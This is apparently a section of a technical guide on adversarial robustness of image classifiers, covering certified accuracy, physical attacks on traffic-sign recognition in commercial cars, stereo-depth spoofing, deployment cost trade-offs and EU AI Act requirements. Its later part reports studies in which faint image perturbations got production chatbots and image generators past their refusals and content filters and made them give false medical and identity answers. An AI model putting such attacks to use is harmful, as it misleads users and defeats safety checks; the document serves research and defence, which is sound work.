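The true robust accuracy lies between the last two figures, because an attack gives an upper bound and a proof gives a lower one. The two figures are less than a percentage point apart, so the proof is nearly as good as it can be for this network, and the low score reflects weakness in the network itself.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and whose label provably stays the same under any change within the budget. The ℓ2 results below come from Hu and colleagues, and the ℓ∞ results from Melis and colleagues.

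| Dataset | Norm and budget | Network | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | BRONet (convolutional) | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | BRONet (convolutional) | 87.2% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues (convolutional) | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues (convolutional) | 53.69% | 35.84% |
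| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet (special Lipschitz design) | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | BRONet (convolutional) | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At 8/255, the best certified accuracy here is 40.39%, while the best adversarially trained convolutional network has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The ImageNet budgets are also very small. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 photograph by one brightness step produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.5, which exceeds even the budget of 1.

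Papers sometimes write ℓ2 budgets as fractions of 255, which makes them easy to confuse with ℓ∞ budgets. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) reports 79.78% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at "8/255" for a smoothed network with learnable activation functions. This is an ℓ2 budget of 0.03, enough to change a single pixel value by eight steps. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every pixel value to change by that much at once, so the image can move 55 times as far in ℓ2 distance.

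### What each method costs

| Method | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Work per image in use | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 93.68% | One pass | None |
| Noise and bilateral filter added | 90.12% | One pass, plus under 0.1% | None |
| Diffusion cleaning | Depends on the number of cleaning steps | Up to several hundred generator steps, then one pass | None |
| Randomized smoothing | Probably a little over 80% for the network in *KAN-Robust-Bench* | About 10,100 passes with a certificate | ℓ2 or ℓ1, with a small chance of error |
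| Lipschitz network (LipNeXt) | 92.7% | One pass | ℓ2 |
| Interval training for 8/255 | 53.69% | One pass, plus a separate program for the proof | ℓ∞ |

The figure for diffusion steps comes from *NADD* (2026). *ADBM* (2024) found that with one sampling method, using fewer steps hardly affected robustness and lowered clean accuracy only slightly, so some of this computation is avoidable. LipNeXt's single pass still takes a lot of computation, because the CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters and the largest ImageNet version has 2 billion. Even so, a Lipschitz network is the most practical choice here for someone who needs a proof with every answer and can accept a small ℓ2 budget. Adversarial training is still better for resisting perturbations of 8/255 when no proof is needed.

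### What a certificate leaves uncovered

A certificate shows that the label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. If a network mistakes a dog for a cat, there can be a valid certificate that the answer will remain "cat". Certified accuracy excludes such cases by using the known test labels, but the correct labels aren't available when the network is in use. The proof also doesn't establish that the picture still shows the same thing after it is changed, as the altered MNIST digits demonstrated.

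The proof also applies only to the stated norm and budget. A radius of 0.58 does not cover changing one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum, which is a change of length 1. Small rotations, stickers and fog usually change the image much more. The network may still classify such images correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

A certificate computed for a photograph from a new source is still valid for that photograph, but the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified may fall, just as clean accuracy does. The guarantee from randomized smoothing applies only to the vote over noisy copies of the image, so a system that runs the network once to save time has no certificate. All of these proofs start from the pixel values that enter the classifier, so they do not cover errors in the camera or in the software that crops and resizes the picture.

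## Testing attacks on physical objects, cameras and complete vehicles

Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't set the pixel values directly, because the camera, the light and the viewing position affect the pixels that reach the network. A car also captures many images of the sign before passing it, and its software determines how the car uses the results. Printed patterns have fooled networks in laboratories since 2016, but most had no effect in the first large test on commercial cars.

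### From a file to an object

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe the conditions in which an attack on a road sign has to work. Of these, distance and angle change fastest. If an object 1 m wide fills 100 pixels at a distance of 10 m, a stop sign 76 cm wide fills 76 pixels at 10 m and 19 pixels at 40 m, and a detail 5 cm wide shrinks from 5 pixels to just over one. From 60° to the side, the sign looks half as wide.

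Sunlight, shade and dirt alter an object's colours. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and a camera may not record a change of a few brightness levels. The attacker usually can't control the background, whereas a digital attack can change the whole image.

Attackers design one pattern to work on average over many simulated views, much as a tester averages over a defence's random choices. A wider range of views generally requires a larger change, according to *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), so physical attacks tend to be visible.

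### Printed photographs, a turtle and stickers

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, and classified the cropped pictures with Inception v3. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images. The table shows the results for a budget of 16/255, and its last column gives the share of successful attacks that printing and photographing undid.

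| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of printouts | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Small steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The attack that worked best on image files worked worst on photographs of printouts, because the printer and camera destroyed most of its finer changes. Adjusting brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of the adversarial images made with the other two attacks, so blur and noise probably did more to weaken the attacks.

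*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone. This time, ordinary one-step and PGD attacks failed after printing, but versions that took the printed result into account often reduced accuracy to zero. An attack may fail when printed because it was designed for digital files, so its failure is weak evidence that the network is safe.

In the 2017 work on simulated views, researchers also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. Inception v3 gave it the chosen label, "rifle", in 82% of the photographs, another wrong label in 16%, and a correct label in 2%. It labelled a printed baseball, altered to be classified as an espresso, as "espresso" in 59% of its photographs and correctly in 10%. It always classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly.

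In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues placed a printed sticker next to a banana on a table. VGG16's classification changed from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99%. They measured success rates only for digitally inserted patches, using 400 images for each patch size. When they tried the printed patch on another company's phone app, it worked only if it filled a large part of the picture.

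Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A small convolutional network classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in every image taken from 15 fixed positions, which were 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60° to the side. It made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled video frames from a car approaching at up to 20 mph. However, the researchers had cropped each image to the sign by hand. With partly random crops, the network gave the chosen wrong label in 70% of cases and a wrong label of any kind in 90%.

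A car must locate a sign before it can classify it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors, which locate objects as well as label them, on the same pictures and videos. Both found the stickered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues argued that the original test had removed most of the effects of distance and angle by cropping closely around the sign, whereas the boxes a detector draws shift around the object. This was a good objection, but it did not show that detectors were safe. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their attack fooled a detector.

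### A test track in 2019

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, attacked the sign recognition of a production car without access to its software. They showed about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs to a substitute network on a television screen, then printed a hand-picked selection of those that did best. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car on a track in the Negev desert at 30–70 km/h, and those that worked did so on almost every lap.

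The 40% applies only to signs that had passed a strict selection, and the rate for all 1,500 would probably be much lower. The 40% also depends on how the team defined success. They counted an attack as successful if the car read the chosen wrong speed or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute, an unexpected effect. They counted it as a failure if the car ignored the sign, although a driver relying on the display would then miss the speed limit.

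### Thirty combinations on four commercial cars

Researchers need to test more than one car to learn how common the weakness is. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from major brands in the United States. Their study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, was presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025 and concerns hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop a car from detecting a sign.

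The team reproduced the published attack methods SIB, FTE and RP2, the last of which produced the stickered stop signs of 2017. Nobody outside the manufacturers can inspect the cars' networks, so the team designed each pattern on one of two public detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars. Three methods and two detectors gave six patterns for each kind of sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack and 30 combinations of function and pattern.

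For each combination, the researchers drove past the sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The table shows the number of drives in which the attack hid the sign.

| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Cars 2, 3 and 4, speed limit | All drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
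| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 | 10% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 | 10% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| All three | 51.6% | 0 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 0 of 54 | 6.67% |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three drives. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

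Although the average success rate was low, two different patterns each completely defeated car 2's stop-sign recognition. Published transfer rates also predicted poorly which attack would work. FTE, whose designers had reported fooling a commercial car, had the highest rate but never succeeded. RP2 had the lowest rate, but one of its two patterns hid a stop sign every time.

Three drives per combination are too few to rule out chance. An attack that works on 60% of drives will fail three times in a row about 6% of the time, so a few of the 28 failures may be attacks that sometimes work. Thirty drives for each would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed during that time. The researchers also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems too high, because it counts all sales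 of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four.

### Cars that remember a sign

The 51.6% and 6.67% figures measure different things. Earlier studies generally averaged an attack's success over video frames taken at different distances. Wang and colleagues recorded whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it, which for a speed limit is just after the car passes the sign.

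This difference matters because many cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears. The team parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, and removed the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still had the sign in memory in every trial, after all three delays. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object in memory for at most three seconds. These cars seem to store the sign's position and delete it only after driving past.

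With such a memory, a car needs only one clear view of the sign to defeat a hiding attack. The memory also helps attacks that use false signs, because the car only has to be fooled once. But memory can't explain all the failures in the 30 combinations, because none of the attacks worked on Car 1, which showed no evidence of such a memory.

Wang and colleagues devised two measures that include the effect of memory, so that researchers can estimate it without buying cars. Let d be the distance over which a network normally detects the sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest view that is enough for the car to memorise a sign. The car then has m = d/(vt) chances to do so. If the approach is divided into n equal stretches and the attack's success rate in stretch i is f_i, then

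success in hiding a sign = (f_1 × f_2 × … × f_n)^(m/n)

success in producing a false sign = 1 − [(1 − f_1) × (1 − f_2) × … × (1 − f_n)]^(m/n)

For example, an attack that always works in one half of the approach and never in the other has an average success rate of 50%, but by these measures it never hides a sign and always produces a false one.

The next table gives the first measure for printed stop signs outdoors, up to 30 m away. The attacker had full access to the networks, which were research models. The last column averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and several values of t.

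| Method | Average success | Success in the weakest 5 m stretch | Success in hiding the sign throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 always worked at 25–30 m, but at 5–10 m the network usually detected the sign. SIB can also produce false signs. On average, it succeeded at this only about a third as often as it did at hiding signs, but with memory included, its success rate was 87.6% for false signs and 45.1% for hiding. When the attacks had to transfer to other networks, the rates were 64.2% for false signs and 12.4% for hiding.

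### Twenty chances to see a sign

The effect of memory is easiest to calculate when a car's chances to detect a sign are all equal and independent. Suppose the car has 20 chances over 30 m. At 30 mph it covers that distance in 2.2 seconds, so it has about one chance every tenth of a second.

| Attack | Success at each moment | Calculation | Success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real sign | 90% | 0.9²⁰ | 12% |
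| Producing a false sign | 10% | 1 − 0.9²⁰ | 88% |

To succeed in half of all approaches, an attack that hides the sign would need a success rate of 96.6% at each moment, while an attack that creates a false sign would need only 3.4%.

Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames show the same pattern in the same light, from almost the same distance and angle. An attack that works in one will probably work in the next. Suppose a hiding attack works in every frame on 90% of days and in no frame on the rest, perhaps because of the weather. Its average success rate per frame is still 90%, but it hides the sign throughout 90% of approaches instead of 12%. Dependence can also hurt the attacker. If the pattern always fails at the same two of the 20 distances and works at the other 18, its average is again 90%, but it never hides the sign for a whole approach.

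The results on real cars suggest that outcomes depend strongly on one another. Morgulis and colleagues' signs behaved the same way on almost every lap, and each of Wang and colleagues' 30 combinations either worked all three times or failed all three times. The two measures multiply the chances as if they were independent, so they give only rough estimates of the real rate, which has to be measured over complete drives.

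A car moving at 5 mph also has more chances to detect a sign than one moving at 30 mph, because it takes six times as long to cover the same distance. The hiding attacks that failed on the parking roof might therefore do somewhat better at road speeds.

### False signs and other recent vehicle tests

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make false traffic signs. The pictures look like logos or graffiti to a person, but sign-recognition software classifies them as stop signs or speed limits. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on two production cars from leading brands. Its average success rate across a range of distances, angles, lighting conditions and sign types was 83.3%. In a simulated driving system, the false stop signs caused an unnecessary emergency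 stop every time.

The difference between 97% here and 6.67% for hiding fits the memory explanation. But the two studies used different attack methods and may have used different cars, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

*The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patterns along the edges of traffic signs that fooled classifiers from various distances and angles. The researchers printed the signs on A4 paper, which is 21 cm wide. At 3 m, a sheet that size fills about as much of the image as a full-sized stop sign at 11 m, so the distances at which the attack worked can't be applied directly to full-sized signs on a road.

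An attack can also steer a vehicle over a long distance. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker's car drives in front of the target car, displays patterns that influence the target's steering, and adjusts them as the two cars move. In a simulator, this attack led the target to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. *Beyond Crash* also tested the attack on a small model car, but a full-sized vehicle has other sensors and safety systems that could interfere.

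### Striped patterns and stereo depth

Some vehicles estimate distance with two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, and the software calculates

distance = (focal length in pixels × distance between the cameras) / shift in pixels

If two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 0.3 m apart, an object 10 m away shifts by 30 pixels between their pictures. The software finds this shift by matching part of one picture to part of the other. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20, 30 and 40 pixels all match equally well. These correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 m, so the software may pick the wrong distance.

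The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of the patterned vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Ordinary striped objects, such as fences, can cause the same mistake without an attacker. The article reports that this weakness affects several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models.

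The team also developed defences. One recognises repeated patterns and stops a conventional algorithm from choosing a wrong match. Another changes how AI models respond to such patterns. The researchers tested their approach in simulations and with a real vehicle at a closed facility. The university's announcement gives no success rates for the attack or the defences, so it shows that the problem exists but not how often it would occur on a road.

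Simply repeating a pattern on a patch doesn't always distort distance estimates. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes one such patch that was 7 m away and was estimated to be 7.1 m away. More elaborate patterns have done better. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered objects in textures that made them blend into the background for stereo cameras. In tests with real camera images and a complete driving system, the textures led to missed obstacles and faulty route planning.

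Measuring the error in a depth estimate requires knowing the true distance. For *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), researchers drove a ground vehicle towards printed patches and collected about 144 image pairs per test. They had no separate distance sensor, so they worked out the reference distances from the images. A laser sensor would have given a more independent check.

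Stereo matching happens outside the image classifier, so making the classifier robust doesn't protect the vehicle from matching errors. A complete test has to include every component that uses the camera.

### What a field test must record

The differences between these studies show which details a reader needs in order to interpret a success rate.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The size and material of each object, and how many designs the team tried before choosing it | Small printouts make distances misleading, and selection raises the success rate. |
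| Distance, angle, speed, light and weather | RP2 worked every time at 25–30 m and only 10% of the time at 5–10 m. |
| The camera, vehicle model and software version | Four cars responded differently to the same patterns, and an update may change the result. |
| What the attacker knew about the system | Full access and transfer can give very different rates. |
| Results for the unaltered object and for a plain sticker of the same size, from the same positions | The car may fail because of the viewpoint, or because any sticker would cover too much. |
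| Any cropping or selection of frames by hand | A real system has to find the object itself. |
| The definition of success, fixed in advance | Ignoring a sign was a failure for Morgulis and colleagues' attack and a success for Wang and colleagues' attacks. |
| Results for whole approaches, and for each stretch of distance | An average over frames can hide one clear view that defeats the attack. |
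| How the team cleared the car's memory between drives | A sign from one drive could otherwise affect the next. |
| What the vehicle displayed and whether it braked or steered | A wrong label or distance doesn't always change how the vehicle behaves. |
| The number of drives, including failures | A few drives can miss an attack that works only sometimes. |

If an attack fails on all of 30 independent drives, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. About 300 failures in a row would lower that limit to 1%. Few teams can do that many drives for every pattern, so it makes sense to search for the worst conditions in a simulator or in front of a screen, then test those on the track. The drives should also be spread over different days, because results from one sunny afternoon may not hold in rain or at dusk.

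## Deciding whether to deploy the network

Whether to deploy a network depends on its robust accuracy and field-test results, but also on who would attack it, how often they would try, and the consequences of each kind of error.

### Who gains from an error

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defences studied a game unconnected to any real security problem. In that game, the attacker receives a random image, may change it only within a small norm bound, and wins if the network mislabels it. They looked for a product or service that someone would want to attack using only invisible changes, and found no compelling case. Real attackers can often choose their own starting image or make changes that anyone would notice.

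The table gives some of their examples, with a cruder method that would serve the attacker better.

| System | Who gains from an error | Cruder method | Its advantage for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign recognition in a car | Someone who wants to cause a crash | Knocking the sign over or covering it | It works in any light and from any angle. |
| Traffic camera that reads licence plates | A driver avoiding fines | Obscuring the plate | It also defeats a person who checks the photograph. |
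| Cash machine that reads cheques | A forger | Ordinary forgery | A bank teller who looks at the picture sees nothing odd. |
| Filter for pirated sports broadcasts | A pirate | Cropping the picture or filming a screen | Viewers tolerate visible changes. |
| Entrance camera with a list of banned faces | A banned person | A disguise | Guards who don't know the face see an ordinary visitor. |

Stop signs sometimes blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks it. A car that does this safely also limits the harm from a sticker that stops the network from detecting a sign.

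In the simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the attacker submits unmodified images until the network misclassifies one. Adversarial training usually makes this attack easier because it lowers clean accuracy. An attacker would need about 200 random images on average to find an error in a network with 99.5% clean accuracy, but only about 16 for a network with 93.6%.

Visible changes can also cause errors in a network that resists faint ones. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line in a random direction across handwritten digits and tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network on them. They found an error after a median of six queries, without using the network's weights.

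Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, had a partly different view. He argued that how often errors occur on random images matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against many networks. Gradient attacks on undefended networks produce errors that meet all three conditions. He thought it was too optimistic in most cases to assume that an attacker is never present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

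### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients.

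Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In the few others they examined closely, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the number of queries can be a poor measure of how much human time an attack takes.

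This evidence has a serious gap because the company's experts saw only pages that left the detector uncertain. A good gradient attack could make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, and the experts would never have seen that page. The incident database likewise contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Talluri also notes the lack of studies that follow attacks on production systems.

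Published lists of supposed real-world attacks give little evidence of how likely a malicious attack is. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases mainly from ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. One recurring problem was that academics had carried out the attack without malice, sometimes on a production system, and it was unclear who else would have a motive to do so.

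There is a good case that attackers prefer crude methods, but it reflects which methods took the least effort in 2022. AI agents can now write some attacks on their own, which probably makes gradient-based attacks easier to carry out.

### Altered images and production chatbots

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. People ask these models whether a news photograph is real or which product to buy, and often trust the answer. An attacker has a reason to keep changes to the image faint, because the user sees the same picture and would notice an obvious change.

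*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) tests this on production models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba and Meta. The table shows results for a budget of 8/255.

| Effect of the altered image | Altered images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls a photograph of a real historical event fake | 8 | 37.5–100% on six models |
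| The model fails to recognise the public figure shown | 90 | 84.4–95.6% on four models |
| The model names the person chosen by the attacker | 90 | 22.2–54.4% on four models |
| An image generator accepts an explicit picture of a kind it had refused | 100 | 70–100% on three models |
| An image generator edits a picture of a public figure, which it had refused to do | 100 | 86% on one model |

The researchers also tested two commercial detectors of explicit images, the closest thing in the study to an ordinary image classifier. Both flagged all ten original pictures with high confidence but missed all 100 altered versions. With a budget four times as large, five of six chatbots responded in every trial that an acne drug known to cause birth defects was safe in pregnancy.

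The attacks had limits. The team chose suitable pictures by hand, and images with prominent text were harder to use because the models could read the text. Some answers mentioned objects that weren't in the visible picture, which could alert the user, and an attentive person could notice some of the changes. Newer versions have since replaced several of the models, so the exact rates may be out of date.

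Zhang and colleagues weaken the claim that faint changes have no practical use, but they don't show that criminals make such changes, and they describe attacks outside the laboratory only as a possibility. Their examples also fit Gilmer and colleagues' argument. A false news story can spread even if some readers notice the alteration, so the change has to be unobtrusive but need not be invisible. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter may not even need the change to be unobtrusive.

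The researchers had no access to the products' weights. They prepared the images on publicly available image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use, and the attacks transferred. Many teams build a classifier by adding a small final layer to a public encoder. Zhang and colleagues did not test such classifiers separately, but three consequences seem likely:

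- Keeping the final layer secret gives little protection, because the attacker can download the rest of the network. The team should test the classifier as if the attacker had its weights.
- Retraining only the final layer leaves the encoder's weaknesses in place.
- One altered image may fool several products, so a second model built on a similar encoder is a poor check on the first.

### The break-even share of attacked images

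A defended network makes more mistakes on unaltered images and fewer on attacked ones. Whether that exchange pays depends on q, the share of images that an attacker has altered. Let a be the clean accuracy that the defence gives up, b the accuracy under attack that it gains, and c the cost of an error on an attacked image divided by the cost of an error on an ordinary one. The defence pays if

q · c · b > (1 − q) · a

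which is the same as

q > a / (a + c · b)

Bunzel lists the figures needed for CIFAR-10. The highest-ranked defended network scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack, and the best ordinary network scores 99.5% on clean images. If the ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, which is close to what strong attacks achieve, then a is 5.9 points and b is 75.28. With equal error costs, the defence pays when attackers have altered more than

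5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28) = 7.3%

of the images. Out of 10,000 images with 1% attacked, the defended network would make about 658 mistakes and the ordinary one about 150. With 10% attacked, the figures would be 823 and 1,045.

| Ordinary network used for comparison | Clean accuracy | Break-even share, equal costs | Break-even share, attacked errors cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available | 99.5% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
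| Similar design | 95.34% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

The first row is for a team that can use any network. The second row is for a team that has to keep a particular design, perhaps because of its hardware. The clean accuracy in the second row comes from a smaller network of the same family.

How much more harm an attacked error does than an ordinary one matters more than small differences in accuracy. If it does a thousand times as much, the defended network does less harm overall than the best ordinary network once attackers alter about 78 images in a million. Most teams can't estimate a share that small, but they may be able to judge whether it is plausible for their service.

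Uncertainty about the defended network's robust accuracy barely changes the break-even share. The 75.28% figure depends on an added step that may weaken the standard attacks. Without that step, the same network has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and the break-even share is still 7.3%. If a better attack reduced robust accuracy to 50%, the break-even share would rise to 10.6%.

The type of attack makes a much larger difference. If attackers use stickers or rotations, and the defended network is only 10 points more accurate than the ordinary one on those images, the break-even share is 37%. The defence is not worth using at any share if it doesn't improve accuracy on the images that attackers send.

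Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an earlier comparison of defended and undefended networks by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. One defended network was worth using if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A second was never the best choice, however often attackers were present, although it was more accurate on clean images than the first and more robust than the undefended network. A team with several candidates should therefore calculate the expected loss of each for several assumptions about how often attackers will be present. The comparison used a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack might have raised the 7.1% threshold.

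The formula treats each image separately, which is wrong for an attacker who needs only one success. If an attack fools the defended network on 24.72% of images and the attacker can try five different ones, the chance that at least one works is about 76%. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to a defence that stops 95% of attempts, since an attacker can try variants and test them privately beforehand. Against such an attacker, the number of attempts the system allows before someone notices is a more useful measure.

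### Safeguards outside the network

Safeguards elsewhere in the system can help without lowering the network's clean accuracy, but the evidence for them is uneven, and each has a known way to fail.

| Safeguard | Evidence or reason for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Second sensor | The attacker has to deceive both sensors. This is a reasonable argument, with little direct measurement behind it. | One object can deceive both. Gilmer and colleagues cite a successful attack on a phone that checks faces with depth and brightness images. |
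| Agreement over time | Cars that remember a sign need only one clear view of it, which makes hiding attacks harder. | One false sighting can be enough to produce a sign that isn't there. |
| Human review | Experts sorted the phishing samples that had left the company's detector uncertain. | The reviewers never see errors that the network makes with confidence. |
| Refusal to answer | Two of Zhang and colleagues' six chatbots declined to identify a person in an altered news article. | Given a second altered article, both named the wrong person in every attempt. |

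When a system requires agreement over time, its designers can choose how many sightings it needs. The table extends the earlier example of a car that has 20 chances to see a sign. At each one, a hiding attack has a 90% probability of working and a false-sign attack has a 10% probability.

| Sightings required | Hiding a real sign succeeds | Creating a false sign succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 88% |
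| 3 | 68% | 32% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | Under 0.001% |

No setting stops both attacks, so the designer has to decide whether missing a real sign or detecting a false one is more dangerous. The figures again assume that the chances are independent.

The value of a second check also depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's. If two checks each miss 5% of attacked images, both will miss only 0.25% if their errors are independent, but still 5% if they fail on the same images. Zhang and colleagues found that an altered photograph of one public figure made Google's reverse image search return results about another. A chatbot that looked the picture up this way would therefore have received false confirmation.

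Several different checks in sequence are harder to defeat than a single check. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, whose first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries. Each layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the end. Attackers also see the result only after a delay, which makes it harder for them to learn from each attempt.

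Human review works better when the reviewer looks at the original picture without first seeing the network's answer. A person would still recognise an explicit photograph that had passed both commercial detectors. But review is slow, and 9,000 samples a month is about 290 a day. Gilmer and colleagues also cite work in which small changes misled people who had little time to look.

The harm done by refusing to classify an input depends on the use. A website can hold a doubtful upload until someone checks it, but a moving car still has to act. Attackers may also provoke refusals to block legitimate users or overload the reviewers.

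Zhang and colleagues suggest a further safeguard, a cryptographic signature that ties a picture to the camera that took it. The signature could reveal that someone had altered the file afterwards. It would not protect against a sticker on a road sign, because the camera would correctly sign a photograph of the sticker.

### What the law and the standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Their instructions must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it. Providers may use backup systems to achieve robustness. The article also names adversarial examples and requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to them.

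These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Many image classifiers are not high-risk, so Article 15 will not apply to them.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, point out that the article contains no parameters, metrics or thresholds. A provider who wants to test an image classifier against it has to decide:

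- which changes to test, and the largest size of each;
- whether the attacker knows the network's weights;
- which attacks to run, with how many steps and restarts, and whether to design one for the particular defence;
- how to choose new photographs for measuring the effect of distribution shift;
- for physical objects, which distances, speeds and weather to cover, and how many trials to run;
- what robust accuracy is high enough.

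These choices can decide the result, because a network that withstands a one-step attack may misclassify nearly every image under PGD. The article does not specify which of the two tests counts.

A single test for every system would also have problems. Tamponi and colleagues argue that providers have to specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. For medical scans, the relevant changes may include a different scanner, patient size or radiation dose, and a test with ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 would reveal little about robustness to them. They propose general standards for all systems, more specific ones for each field, and a shared collection of test methods that providers can add to. This seems better than one perturbation budget for every system, but someone still has to write the standards for each field.

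European standards are meant to supply the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists separate requests for specifications on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that a provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to have met the matching requirement. It also warns that European standards usually avoid hard questions of value, and how many errors are acceptable is partly such a question.

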